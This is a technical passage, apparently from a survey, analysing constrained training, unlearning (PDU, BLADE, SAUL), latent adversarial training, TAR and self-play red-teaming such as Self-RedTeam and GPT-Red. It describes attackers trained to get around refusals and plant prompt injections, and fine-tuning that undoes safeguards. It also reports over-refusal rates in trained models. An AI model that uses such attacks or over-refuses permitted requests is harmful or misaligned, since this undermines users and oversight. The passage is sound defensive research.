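The theorem bounds both the loss of helpfulness and the violation of the limit. Part of each bound shrinks as 1/√K over K rounds, and the rest depends on the number of labels and how well the preference data covers possible answers. The bounds apply to a model drawn at random from all K rounds. If half of those models have a cost of 1 and half have a cost of −1, the average meets a limit of 0, but the last model may violate it if a developer deploys that one.

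The theorem also assumes that some model stays strictly below the limit, that the developer knows an upper bound related to the best multiplier, and that each round finds the best answer distribution within a specified class. Du and colleagues leave optimization over network weights, which can be non-convex, to future work.

Most of their experiments keep the multiplier λ fixed. At λ = 2, 3 or 4, the method did better than most other methods on a safety test set for Alpaca-7B, but worse than the model from the third round of Safe RLHF. Adjusting λ for less than an hour, starting from the model trained at λ = 2, improved the results considerably. This supports adjusting the multiplier, although the adjusted model also had extra training and used a separate cost model.

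A guarantee for the last model comes from Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. Their optimistic method predicts the next model and multiplier, then uses these predictions to correct the actual updates. In the experiments, they apply the idea only to the multiplier, replacing the latest violation v_t with

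```
2 v_t − v_(t−1)
```

If the violation falls from 1 to 0.4, this value is −0.2, so the multiplier starts to fall before the model meets the limit. This counteracts the overshoot in the one-weight example.

Li and colleagues prove that, when optimization is exact and covers all answer distributions, the error of the latest model and multiplier shrinks by a constant factor per step. They assume that rewards are bounded, that some model meets every limit with a margin, and that the original model gives every possible answer at least some minimum probability p_min.

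For a model with trainable weights, the theorem guarantees only that training ends in a neighborhood of the optimum. It assumes that answer probabilities change smoothly with the weights and that every update is nearly exact. The size of the neighborhood depends on p_min, which is below 10⁻⁴⁵⁰ for 100-token answers from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so the guarantee may be very weak in practice.

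To show why the correction matters, Li and colleagues use a model with two possible answers and a limit of 0.3 on the probability of the more rewarding one. The optimistic updates converged, but the standard ones did not. Linearizing the standard updates near the optimum shows that whether they converge depends on their order. At the step sizes used, simultaneous updates multiply the deviation from the optimum by about 1.02 per step, so it grows, whereas alternating updates multiply it by about 0.985, so it shrinks. The example is therefore a weaker argument against methods that alternate, as Safe RLHF does.

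Li and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B with high learning rates, 5 × 10⁻⁵ for the model and 0.5 for the multiplier, to make standard training unstable. The optimistic method met the safety limit and scored better on both objectives, but the scores came from learned reward and safety models instead of human judges. A comparison with standard training at lower rates would show whether the optimistic method also helps a well-tuned run.

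### Limits on the retain loss

*Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (Entesari, Hatami and colleagues, 2025) introduces primal-dual unlearning (PDU), which uses a multiplier λ to limit the retain loss to a chosen multiple of its original value. The forget loss is the squared gap between the largest logit and the mean logit, averaged over the tokens of each answer. It is zero when the model assigns equal probability to every token in the vocabulary at each position. PDU first trains the model with λ fixed, then alternates between one update of the model and one update of λ.

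To show that the multiplier can find the constrained optimum, Entesari and colleagues assume that both losses are convex in the model's output function. They acknowledge that this may not hold exactly for a network with a finite number of weights.

They trained models to forget 20 TOFU authors. Forget success below combines three measures of forgetting, and higher values mean more forgetting.

| Method | Utility, Llama-3.2-3B | Forget success, Llama-3.2-3B | Utility, Llama-3.1-8B | Forget success, Llama-3.1-8B |
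|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0.645 | 0.694 | 0.649 | 0.693 |
| NPO | 0.514 | 0.676 | 0.652 | 0.739 |
| RMU | 0.644 | 0.561 | 0.657 | 0.900 |
| PDU | 0.680 | 0.914 | 0.725 | 0.960 |

PDU did better than the other methods on both measures, but Entesari and colleagues kept the trade-off weight at 1 in every baseline that used one. They say they lacked the computing resources for extensive tuning. They also criticize other methods for excessive forgetting, but the model trained with PDU forgot much more than the retrained model.

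On MUSE's news articles, PDU lowered Llama-2-7B's score on the knowledge it was meant to keep, from 0.555 to 0.397. With gradient difference, the score fell only to 0.482, but the model forgot slightly less of what it was meant to forget. A limit on the retain loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the model keeps a similar share of its knowledge.

### Oscillation in PDU, and BLADE's slower release

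*BLADE* reports recurring oscillations in PDU's retain loss. Its PDU runs used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ for the model and 5 (on TOFU) or 1 (on MUSE) for the multiplier, so the multiplier's rate was 500,000 or 100,000 times the model's. In the one-weight example, a ratio of 100,000 causes oscillation unless the curvature is above 630. That figure doesn't transfer directly to a language model, but lowering the multiplier's learning rate is an obvious thing to try before changing the method.

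BLADE takes three retain steps before each outer step, which minimizes the clamped entropy loss plus an augmented Lagrangian term. The multiplier rises quickly and falls slowly. With v as the retain loss minus its limit,

```
v > 0:   λ ← λ + 0.1 |v|
v ≤ 0:   λ ← λ − 0.01 |v|
```

It therefore takes ten steps below the limit to undo the change in λ from one step equally far above it. This makes the effective limit stricter than the one that was set. If batch noise in v is normally distributed, λ stops drifting only when the average retain loss is about 0.9 standard deviations of that noise below the limit.

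The table gives a combined score for forgetting and retention, averaged over five random seeds.

| Task | PDU | BLADE |
|---|---|---|
| TOFU, 2 authors, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.690 | 0.808 |
| TOFU, 20 authors, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.797 | 0.803 |
| TOFU, 20 authors, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.857 | 0.836 |
| MUSE books | 0.600 | 0.818 |
| MUSE news | 0.577 | 0.544 |

Neither method was better in every test, but BLADE handled larger and successive unlearning requests more reliably. PDU's score dropped to 0.005 with four times as many news articles to forget, and to 0.02 after two unlearning requests in a row. BLADE stayed between 0.523 and 0.552 in the same tests.

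The slow release probably isn't the main reason, since BLADE also uses a bounded forget loss and trains only LoRA matrices. BLADE scored 0.823 on the MUSE books. Training all the weights lowered that to 0.459, and switching to a forget loss based on logit gaps, like PDU's, lowered it to zero. The constraint matters too, since removing the multiplier and the penalty lowered the score to 0.233.

On three tasks, the researchers also varied how fast λ falls, from a hundredth of the speed at which it rises to the same speed. When the two speeds are equal, the update is symmetric, like PDU's. Scores differed by at most 0.07 across these settings, so a symmetric update does not by itself cause collapse. But a large penalty can. On the MUSE books, raising the penalty strength from 0.1 to 0.5 destroyed the model's utility.

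### A limit on forgetting

Choi, Yang and Park (2026), in *SAUL*, reverse the roles and minimize the retain loss while requiring enough forgetting. With ℓ_f as the ordinary loss on the forget data, which is high when the model has forgotten the answers, the problem and the multiplier's update are

```
minimize L_r(θ)   subject to   ℓ_f(θ) ≥ α

λ ← max(0, λ + μ (α − ℓ_f(θ)))
```

The setting μ is the strength of the augmented Lagrangian's penalty. Once the model has forgotten enough, λ falls, and SAUL skips the forget steps when λ reaches zero. The multipliers in PDU and BLADE don't turn off the forget steps this way, but BLADE's forget loss has a similar effect because its gradient becomes zero for tokens that are already uncertain enough.

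SAUL keeps a separate AdamW state for each loss, so Adam would largely cancel a constant or slowly changing factor on the forget gradient, as in the earlier one-weight example. The multiplier therefore mainly turns forgetting on or off, and its exact size matters less than it would if the losses shared one state.

SAUL also uses sharpness-aware minimization for the retain loss. For the forget loss, it computes the gradient at a nearby point where the model would remember more.

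The TOFU experiments provide unusually direct evidence for using a constraint, because they add it to several methods while keeping the amount of forgetting similar. The table gives GPT-judged scores for knowledge outside the forget set after Llama-3.2-1B unlearned two authors. The original model scored 81.9.

| Method | Without constraint | With constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Separate AdamW states | 61.9 | 64.8 |
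| Sharp Min–Max | 62.6 | 67.1 |
| Sharpness-aware forgetting | 55.2 | 57.6 |
| SAUL | 57.3 | 72.8 |

The constraint helped in every comparison. In SAUL, most of the gain came from questions about real authors, where the score rose from 41.4 to 71.4. These authors resemble the invented ones, so unnecessary forgetting is likely to affect them first. The models trained without the constraint had all already forgotten the two authors, so further forget steps could only do damage.

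The developer might achieve much of the same gain more simply, without a multiplier, by alternating as usual and skipping forget steps whenever ℓ_f is above α. The comparison doesn't include this control.

The advantage was much smaller on other benchmarks. On WMDP, SAUL kept an MMLU score of 54.2%, compared with 54.0% for BLUR, which uses projection to prioritize forgetting. On the MUSE books, SAUL led to more forgetting than BLUR and preserved about the same amount of other knowledge, but its results varied more between runs.

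### Several rewards and normalization

Many reinforcement learning methods normalize rewards, which can also weaken a multiplier. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, the model writes several answers to each prompt. Training subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the reward is r − λc, where r scores helpfulness and c scores harm. If all the answers to a prompt are equally helpful, dividing by the standard deviation of the reward cancels λ, so a multiplier of 0.01 penalizes harm as strongly as a multiplier of 10. But if helpfulness has a standard deviation of 10 and λc varies independently with a standard deviation of 1, the combined standard deviation is about 10. A difference of 1 in λc then becomes only 0.1 after normalization, so the harm score has almost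 no influence on training for that prompt.

Normalizing r and c separately before applying λ avoids both effects. The multiplier's update still needs the raw harm scores, because normalized scores average zero in every group. With a limit of zero, that average would never indicate a violation, however harmful the answers were.

### Choosing a limit

A limit is easier to explain than a weight when it applies to something the developer cares about, such as the share of harmful answers. Safe RLHF instead limits an average harm score. If 99 answers each have a score of −1 and one has a score of 99, the average is zero, so many safe answers can offset a very harmful one. Hounie and colleagues avoid this averaging by giving each training example its own limit and multiplier.

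The limit's effectiveness also depends on how accurately harm is measured. In the second and third rounds of Safe RLHF, the cost models correctly classified about 85% of test answers as safe or unsafe. A language model can therefore satisfy the limit on cost scores and still produce more harm than the developer intended.

In unlearning, the limits also require tuning. BLADE sets its limit as a multiple of the average retain loss in an initial repair loop, using 0.85 on TOFU and 3.2 on MUSE. Choi and colleagues say that SAUL's best threshold may depend on the data, the model and the amount to forget. The developer also has to choose the multiplier's learning rate and, with an augmented Lagrangian, the strength of the penalty.

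Some limits are impossible to meet. If the lowest possible retain loss is 0.5 and the limit is 0.3, λ rises by at least 0.2 times its learning rate at every step. Eventually the retain loss dominates training and the model stops forgetting. PDU avoids this at the start by setting the limit above the original model's retain loss, so the original model already meets it. Du and colleagues point out that a model can satisfy a harm limit by refusing harmful questions. Adding a limit on over-refusal could make it impossible to meet both limits if the model can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones.

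Chittepu and colleagues note that the best multiplier λ may not be finite, so they search only up to a maximum. Du and colleagues also cap λ. If λ reaches its cap and stays there, training becomes joint updating with a fixed weight, and the constraint remains violated.

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes constrained training with a fixed penalty, which avoids the oscillating multiplier. In the one-weight example, adding w · max(0, 1 − θ) to the loss puts the minimum exactly at the limit for any w of at least m. The developer still has to find a large enough w, but doesn't need an exact value.

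## Training against an adversary: research runs and a large-scale report

An attacker in adversarial training changes in response to the model, as a constraint multiplier does, but it has many more variables. Training stability depends partly on whether the attacker starts afresh for each batch or has weights that carry over from one batch to the next.

The attack that a fresh search finds depends only on the model's current weights, the batch and the random starting point. If the search always finds the worst attack, each model step descends the worst-case loss. That loss is a fixed function of the weights, so small steps do not circle as they do in the game xy. If the attacker instead keeps its own weights between steps, its attacks also depend on its past updates, which makes cycles possible.

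### Latent adversarial training

In latent adversarial training (LAT), the attacker changes the model's activations instead of the text. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, state the objective as

```
minimize over θ:   Σ_i   max      L( g_θ( f_θ(x_i) + δ_i ), y_i )
                       ‖δ_i‖ ≤ ε
```

The early layers f_θ turn the input x_i into activations, and the remaining layers g_θ turn those into an output. The attacker picks a perturbation δ_i of size at most ε to raise the loss on the desired answer y_i, and training adjusts the model to lower that loss.

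Since δ_i = 0 is always allowed, the worst-case loss is never below the loss on clean inputs. A model with a worst-case loss close to zero would therefore do well on both clean and perturbed inputs. But adversarial training typically lowers image classifiers' accuracy on clean images. Suppose one feature correctly identifies the class of 95% of images but can be reversed by a small allowed perturbation, while another is correct for 80% and no allowed perturbation affects it. A classifier that relies on the first feature scores 95% on clean images and 5% under attack, while one that relies on the second scores 80% on both.

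The trade-off depends on whether the attacker perturbs a model's inputs or its internal activations. Casper and colleagues trained ResNet-50 models on ImageNet with perturbations of many sizes, applied to either the pixels or the activations of a late layer. Every point on the Pareto frontier between clean accuracy and robustness to unfamiliar attacks came from a model trained with perturbed activations. Training with perturbed pixels often made the network more vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

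For language models, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attacker a target, a specific harmful answer. With P for the probability of an answer under perturbation, the two losses are

```
attacker, over δ:   −log P(harmful answer) − log(1 − P(refusal))
model, over θ:      −log P(refusal) − log(1 − P(harmful answer)) + L_clean
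```

The two sides have opposite aims, but their losses don't sum to a constant, so this is not exactly a zero-sum game. Unlike in gradient ascent, the gradient of −log(1 − P) shrinks as the model becomes less likely to produce the harmful answer. For a single token with probability p, the gradient with respect to that token's logit is p.

L_clean protects utility and applies only to unperturbed inputs. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, it was the ordinary training loss on harmless conversations, interleaved with the adversarial training. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it was the KL divergence from the original model's predictions on such conversations. The KL divergence generally worked better. Sheshadri and colleagues say that interleaving training on harmless data is one of the keys to stability. The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct in percent, with attack success averaged over six attacks.

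| Training | Attack success | MMLU | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.6 | 63.8 | 100 |
| Refusal training | 6.0 | 63.9 | 100 |
| Refusal training with perturbations | 1.8 | 61.3 | 99.8 |

The method in the last row adds perturbations to both the input embeddings (the vectors that represent the tokens) and later activations. It used about nine times as much computation as refusal training alone. The model became more robust, but its MMLU score fell by 2.6 points. There were almost no additional refusals at first, but there were many more in later tests with harder prompts.

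They also tested two unlearning methods on WMDP with and without LAT. After repeated training on two forget examples, the models unlearned without LAT recovered 74.7% of the lost performance on average, and those unlearned with LAT recovered 59.9%.

### Why a long inner search acts like a very fast player

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the settings for Apple's implementation of LAT. The attacker takes 16 gradient steps on the perturbation at a learning rate of 0.001, and the model then takes 4 AdamW steps at 0.00008.

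The ratio of these rates, 12.5, is a poor measure of which player is faster, because one rate applies to activations and the other to weights. It matters more that the model stays fixed while the attacker searches. A search with K steps per model step resembles a persistent attacker that learns K times as fast. As K grows, the attacker comes close to its best response before every model update, which is the limit that two-timescale theorems describe.

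The two-player game f(x, y) = −x²/2 + xy − y²/4 shows what can go wrong with a short search. Here x is the model, y is the attacker, and the attacker's best response is 2x. Suppose y restarts at 0 before each model update and takes K steps at a rate of 0.1. Then

```
y after K steps:           2x (1 − 0.95^K)
slope of f for the model:  x (1 − 2 · 0.95^K)
```

| Attacker steps K | 8 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
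| Slope for the model | −0.33x | 0.12x | 0.92x |

With 8 search steps, the slope has the wrong sign, so the model moves away from the equilibrium at 0. With 14 or more, it moves toward 0. With an unlimited search, the slope is x, the same as the slope of the worst-case loss x²/2. A search that is too short can therefore train the model in the wrong direction, even with very small model steps.

### Latent training without a target

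Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment*, argue that a fixed harmful answer exposes the model to too narrow a range of failures. In their version, from October 2026, the attacker learns 64 perturbations at once:

```
maximize over v_1, …, v_64:   ‖ [c_1, …, c_64] ‖_*     with every ‖v_k‖ = 1
```

Here c_k is the average change that perturbation v_k causes in a later layer on a batch of harmful prompts. The nuclear norm ‖·‖_* is the sum of a matrix's singular values. It is high when the changes are large and point in different directions, so it rewards the attacker for both strength and variety.

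The model trains to refuse harmful prompts under every perturbation and to answer harmless ones as the original model did. In the published loss, the term for harmless prompts also applies the perturbations, so no term covers unperturbed inputs directly.

In each round, the attacker takes 10 steps from a random start and the model takes 20, so this method has fewer inner steps than outer steps. The attacker's search still comes close to converging. In one trace, the share of sampled outputs counted as harmful rose from 17% to 72% in two steps, then stayed between 62% and 72%. The perturbations stay fixed until the next round, so the model's 20 steps resemble joint updating on fixed data.

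Chen and colleagues compared their method with their own runs of targeted LAT. Below, harm is the average score over seven attacks, and over-refusal is the percentage of OR-Bench's harmless but risky-sounding prompts that the model refused.

| Model | Harm: original | Harm: targeted | Harm: target-free | Over-refusal: original | Over-refusal: targeted | Over-refusal: target-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
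| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 21.5 | 12.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 10.0 | 38.4 | 19.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 5.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 | 4.2 |

The target-free method did better than targeted LAT on both measures in all three models, but it still roughly doubled or more than tripled the original over-refusal rate, depending on the model. Llama refused 38.4% of the OR-Bench prompts after targeted LAT, whereas the trained Llama model answered 99.8% of harmless requests in Sheshadri and colleagues' test. The settings and the difficulty of the prompts both differed, and an easy test can miss most over-refusal.

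The lower over-refusal rates may partly come from the data. Chen and colleagues included 1,000 other OR-Bench prompts in their training data, and training on these would help any method on this benchmark. They don't state whether the targeted LAT runs also used them.

A more controlled test varied only the perturbations used to train Qwen. Without an attacker, the training loss fell fastest but the model was the least robust. A single targeted perturbation helped somewhat. Sixty-four varied perturbations protected the model as well as 512 did, which suggests that variety matters more than number.

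### Simulated fine-tuning in TAR

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can fine-tune them, so a safeguard in an open model also has to survive further training. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, introduced TAR, which simulates such fine-tuning during training. The attacker is a temporary copy φ of the model's own weights:

```
repeat:
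    φ = θ,  g = 0,  S_φ = new optimizer state
    K times:
        φ = φ − step(S_φ, ∇L_attack(φ))
        at selected steps:  g = g + ∇L_TR(φ)
    g = g / number of selected steps
    θ = θ − step(S_θ, λ_TR · g + λ_retain · ∇L_retain(θ))
```

L_attack is the ordinary training loss on hazardous text. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the model remains uncertain about that text after the simulated fine-tuning. The retain loss is the ordinary loss on harmless text plus the squared distance between the model's activations and its activations at the start of this training. Each update to θ combines the tamper-resistance and retain losses with fixed weights, and each simulated attack starts with new optimizer state.

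TAR applies the gradient computed at φ directly to θ. The exact gradient would also account for how changing θ changes the path of fine-tuning. For one plain gradient step with learning rate η, this correction multiplies ∇L_TR(φ) by I − ηH, where H is the Hessian of L_attack. If ηH is 0.01 in some direction, each step multiplies the gradient in that direction by 0.99, and 64 steps multiply it by about 0.53. TAR's approximation would then be almost twice the exact gradient in that direction, but it avoids computing second derivatives for billions of weights.

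The choice of L_TR strongly affected the results. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to raise the attacker's own loss, that loss rose sharply in the first few simulated steps but stayed low later, so the attacker recovered quickly. When they rewarded high entropy instead, the attacker eventually failed at every simulated step. Entropy has a maximum, so this loss cannot fall without limit.

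For hazardous knowledge, they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for 750 outer steps with 64 simulated steps each, 48,000 in total. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions and on the MMLU subjects unrelated to them. The last column averages results over up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them several times longer than the simulated ones.

| Training | Other subjects | Biology, before attacks | Biology, after attacks |
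|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| Initial safeguard only | 59.7 | 27.3 | 61.6 |
| TAR, λ_TR = 1 | 62.5 | 29.3 | 39.9 |
| TAR, λ_TR = 4 | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |

The initial safeguard, an unlearning step before the simulated attacks begin, accounts for 7.6 of the 12.6 points that the final model lost on other subjects. With λ_TR = 1, the model did better on these subjects than after the initial safeguard alone, so the retain loss probably repaired some of the earlier damage. Raising λ_TR to 4 increased the model's resistance by 4.7 points but lowered its performance on other subjects by 7.8 points. Across biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, TAR lowered performance on other subjects by an average of 10.6 points.

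Tamirisa and colleagues compared simulated fine-tuning loops of 8, 16, 32 and 64 steps, then attacked each model with 1,000 steps. Longer loops gave longer protection, as the attacker's loss stayed higher and took longer to fall. They chose 64 steps as a compromise between protection and the computation required. With 64-step loops, protection was consistent for 500 attack steps, but between 500 and 1,000 steps it varied with the order of the attacker's data.

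The range of simulated attackers mattered too. Adding a kind of attacker that had defeated an earlier version lowered biology accuracy after that attack from 58.7% to 29.7%, and the average over all attacks from 44.9% to 35.2%.

TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time with the TAR model and 72.5% of the time with the ordinary model. TAR also lowered the score on a conversation benchmark from 8.1 to 6.3. An evaluation in May 2026 found that attackers could still undo safeguards of this kind.

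### One model in both roles

An attacker that keeps learning can build on what worked earlier, so the defender has to keep adapting. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which a single language model plays both roles. The model rewrites a given request as the attacker, trying to provoke a bad response, and then answers the rewritten request as the defender. Classifiers or reward models evaluate the result, and reinforcement learning updates the same weights for both roles.

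Self-RedTeam combines features of the two cases that this field often confuses. It has one set of weights, but the loss in each role depends on how the model currently plays the other role. If one weight affected only attacks and another only defenses, training could move the two in a circle, as in the game xy, even though they belong to the same model. Sharing weights therefore doesn't rule out rotation in self-play, although it does in plain descent on a forget loss and a retain loss.

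Liu and colleagues found it critical to normalize the reinforcement signal separately for each role. Suppose the defender wins 90% of rounds, a win earns 1 and a loss earns −1. Pooled over both roles, the rewards have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so normalization leaves them unchanged. Within each role, it gives

| Role and outcome | Share of rounds | Pooled | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender wins | 90% | 1 | 0.33 |
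| Defender loses | 10% | −1 | −3 |
| Attacker wins | 10% | 1 | 3 |
| Attacker loses | 90% | −1 | −0.33 |

Pooled normalization reinforces almost everything the defender does and discourages almost everything the attacker does, while separate normalization gives most of the weight to rare outcomes. In theory, subtracting a constant from all rewards does not change the average policy gradient, so the main benefits of separate normalization are probably less noise and a better balance between the roles.

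They also prove that, at a Nash equilibrium, the defender gives a safe response to every prompt, as judged by the reward model. The proof assumes that a plain refusal always scores zero, so the defender can guarantee itself at least zero by refusing. If it gave an unsafe, negatively scored response to any prompt, the attacker could switch to that prompt and push the defender below zero, which contradicts the equilibrium.

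The theorem doesn't show that training reaches an equilibrium, and it doesn't rule out over-refusal. Suppose there is a harmful prompt to which no response earns more than zero. If the attacker always uses that prompt and the defender refuses everything, neither can gain by changing its own behavior, so this is also an equilibrium.

Self-RedTeam's rewards discourage this outcome. The attacker rewrites harmless requests as well as harmful ones and earns a reward if the defender refuses a harmless one. Another reward keeps each rewritten request in its original category, so the defender keeps receiving both kinds. Liu and colleagues report that training on the game's rewards produced safe models that rarely refused harmless requests, but that it could make the models worse at ordinary conversation. They therefore offer an optional loss on example answers that the model wrote earlier.

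The Self-RedTeam experiments tested five models with 3 to 14 billion weights on 14 safety benchmarks. For models that already had safety training, Self-RedTeam lowered attack success by 95% in the best case. Its attacks were also 17.8% more varied, by a measure of semantic similarity, than those of an attacker trained against a fixed defender. That attacker's attacks were varied at first but later converged on a few themes.

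### Two models that take turns

A developer can also train two separate models in turn, freezing one while the other learns. Each frozen opponent gives the learner a fixed objective, which makes a single turn easier to tune. But stable turns don't guarantee that the whole process is stable. Consider the game

```
f(x, y) = x²/2 + 2xy − y²/2
```

where the model x minimizes and the attacker y maximizes. Small simultaneous steps spiral in to the equilibrium at (0, 0). If each player instead trains to its optimum before the other starts, x moves to −2y and y then moves to 2x, so y becomes −4 times its previous value. Each round takes the players four times as far from the equilibrium, even though every turn converges.

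Mixing harmless data into the model's turns can prevent this. Suppose the loss on this data is wx²/2. The model's best response is then −2y/(1 + w), and each round multiplies y by −4/(1 + w), so the process converges when w is above 3. The harmless data can therefore stabilize training as well as protect utility. In a real model, the two losses usually have different minima, so giving the harmless data more weight also changes where training converges. Shorter turns would stabilize the example without changing the objective.

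### GPT-Red

In July 2026, OpenAI described a much larger run in *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026). The company trained an attacker, starting from GPT-5.5, to get around refusals and find prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that a model reads. Training the attacker took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of recent GPT-5 models. Wallace and colleagues call the run the largest safety training run documented so far.

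In their self-play algorithm, the attacker and several defenders learn at the same time:

1. The system picks a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker.
2. The attacker tries out attacks on that defender and submits one.
3. Automatic checks give the attacker a reward of 0 if it broke the rules of the task.
4. The defender continues its task with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earns a reward for reaching its goal, and the defender for resisting and finishing its original task.
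6. Reinforcement learning updates both.

The abstract also describes the defenders as learning simultaneously, but the account of the final run lists past models up to GPT-5.5 as defenders and does not specify how many of them kept learning. The attacker also trained on ordinary tasks to preserve skills such as following instructions, which serves the same purpose as a retain loss.

Wallace and colleagues call self-play training "healthy and stable". Their evidence comes from separate, controlled experiments on conflicts between instructions, with a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender. The attacker's success rate repeatedly fell as the defender learned to resist one approach and rose again when the attacker found another. Meanwhile, the defender's robustness on held-out tests rose almost steadily.

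A fluctuating success rate could reflect either progress or cycling. In the game xy, for example, the players keep responding to each other, but neither makes lasting progress. A better test is to match attackers and defenders saved at different points in training. If the players were cycling, later attackers would lose to some earlier defenders. Wallace and colleagues ran this test and found that later attackers did better against all the saved defenders, with few exceptions. This is good evidence that the attacker's improvement lasted, at least in the smaller experiment.

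They also compared self-play with training against two attackers that did not learn, one of which could try out its attacks on the defender first. Self-play gave the fastest improvement and the most robust defender. This supports using an attacker that learns, but it doesn't show that both players have to learn at once. Testing that would require an attacker that had the same amount of training but took turns learning with the defender.

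In preliminary runs with a single defender, the attacker often ended up using only a narrow class of attacks. In a later run against nine frozen defenders, attacks that succeeded on one defender often failed on the others, so the attacker had learned to adapt to its opponent. Attackers trained against a fixed defender also did worse against unfamiliar ones, which agrees with Liu and colleagues' results. But the nine defenders were frozen too, so varied opponents may matter as much as opponents that learn.

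The rewards discourage over-refusal in some tasks more than in others. In the prompt-injection tasks, the defender has to ignore the injected instruction and still finish its work, so stopping whenever something looks suspicious doesn't earn the full reward. In the refusal tasks, the defender scores higher the further its answer is from a maximally harmful one. A refusal scores well even when a helpful, safe answer was possible, so other training has to preserve helpfulness.

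OpenAI then trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks alongside ordinary tasks. The developers sorted the attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. On these and other held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. In a separate exercise, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's new attacks succeeded, and GPT-5.6 resisted every attack in a collection written by people. The tests of GPT-5.6 also cover over-refusal.

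### What a report of a stable run can establish

OpenAI's report shows that adversarial training at this scale is possible. The attacker did not collapse into a single style of attack, and it remained useful against models and tasks it had not trained on. Small experiments could not have established this, because a method that works on a model with a few billion weights may fail on a much larger one.

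We can't tell from the final run which choices made it work, because it combined a strong starting model, many tasks, several defenders, extra training on ordinary tasks and a great deal of computation. Perhaps a single defender would have worked with a different learning rate, or two models taking turns would have done as well with less computation. We also can't tell from a successful run how often similar runs fail, since developers usually publish the one that worked.

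The same problem affects the results for GPT-5.6. The model differs from earlier ones in much more than its exposure to GPT-Red, and OpenAI had been using earlier versions of the attacker since GPT-5.2. A second GPT-5.6, trained identically but without these attacks, would show how much the attacks contributed to the model's robustness and whether they increased over-refusal.

Repeating the whole run would be very expensive, but a company could distinguish between several of these explanations for much less by branching from a checkpoint saved late in training. One branch would continue unchanged, another would freeze the attacker, and a third would use a single defender, all with the same remaining computation. The company would then match the resulting attackers and defenders against each other across branches and test every defender on harmless prompts.
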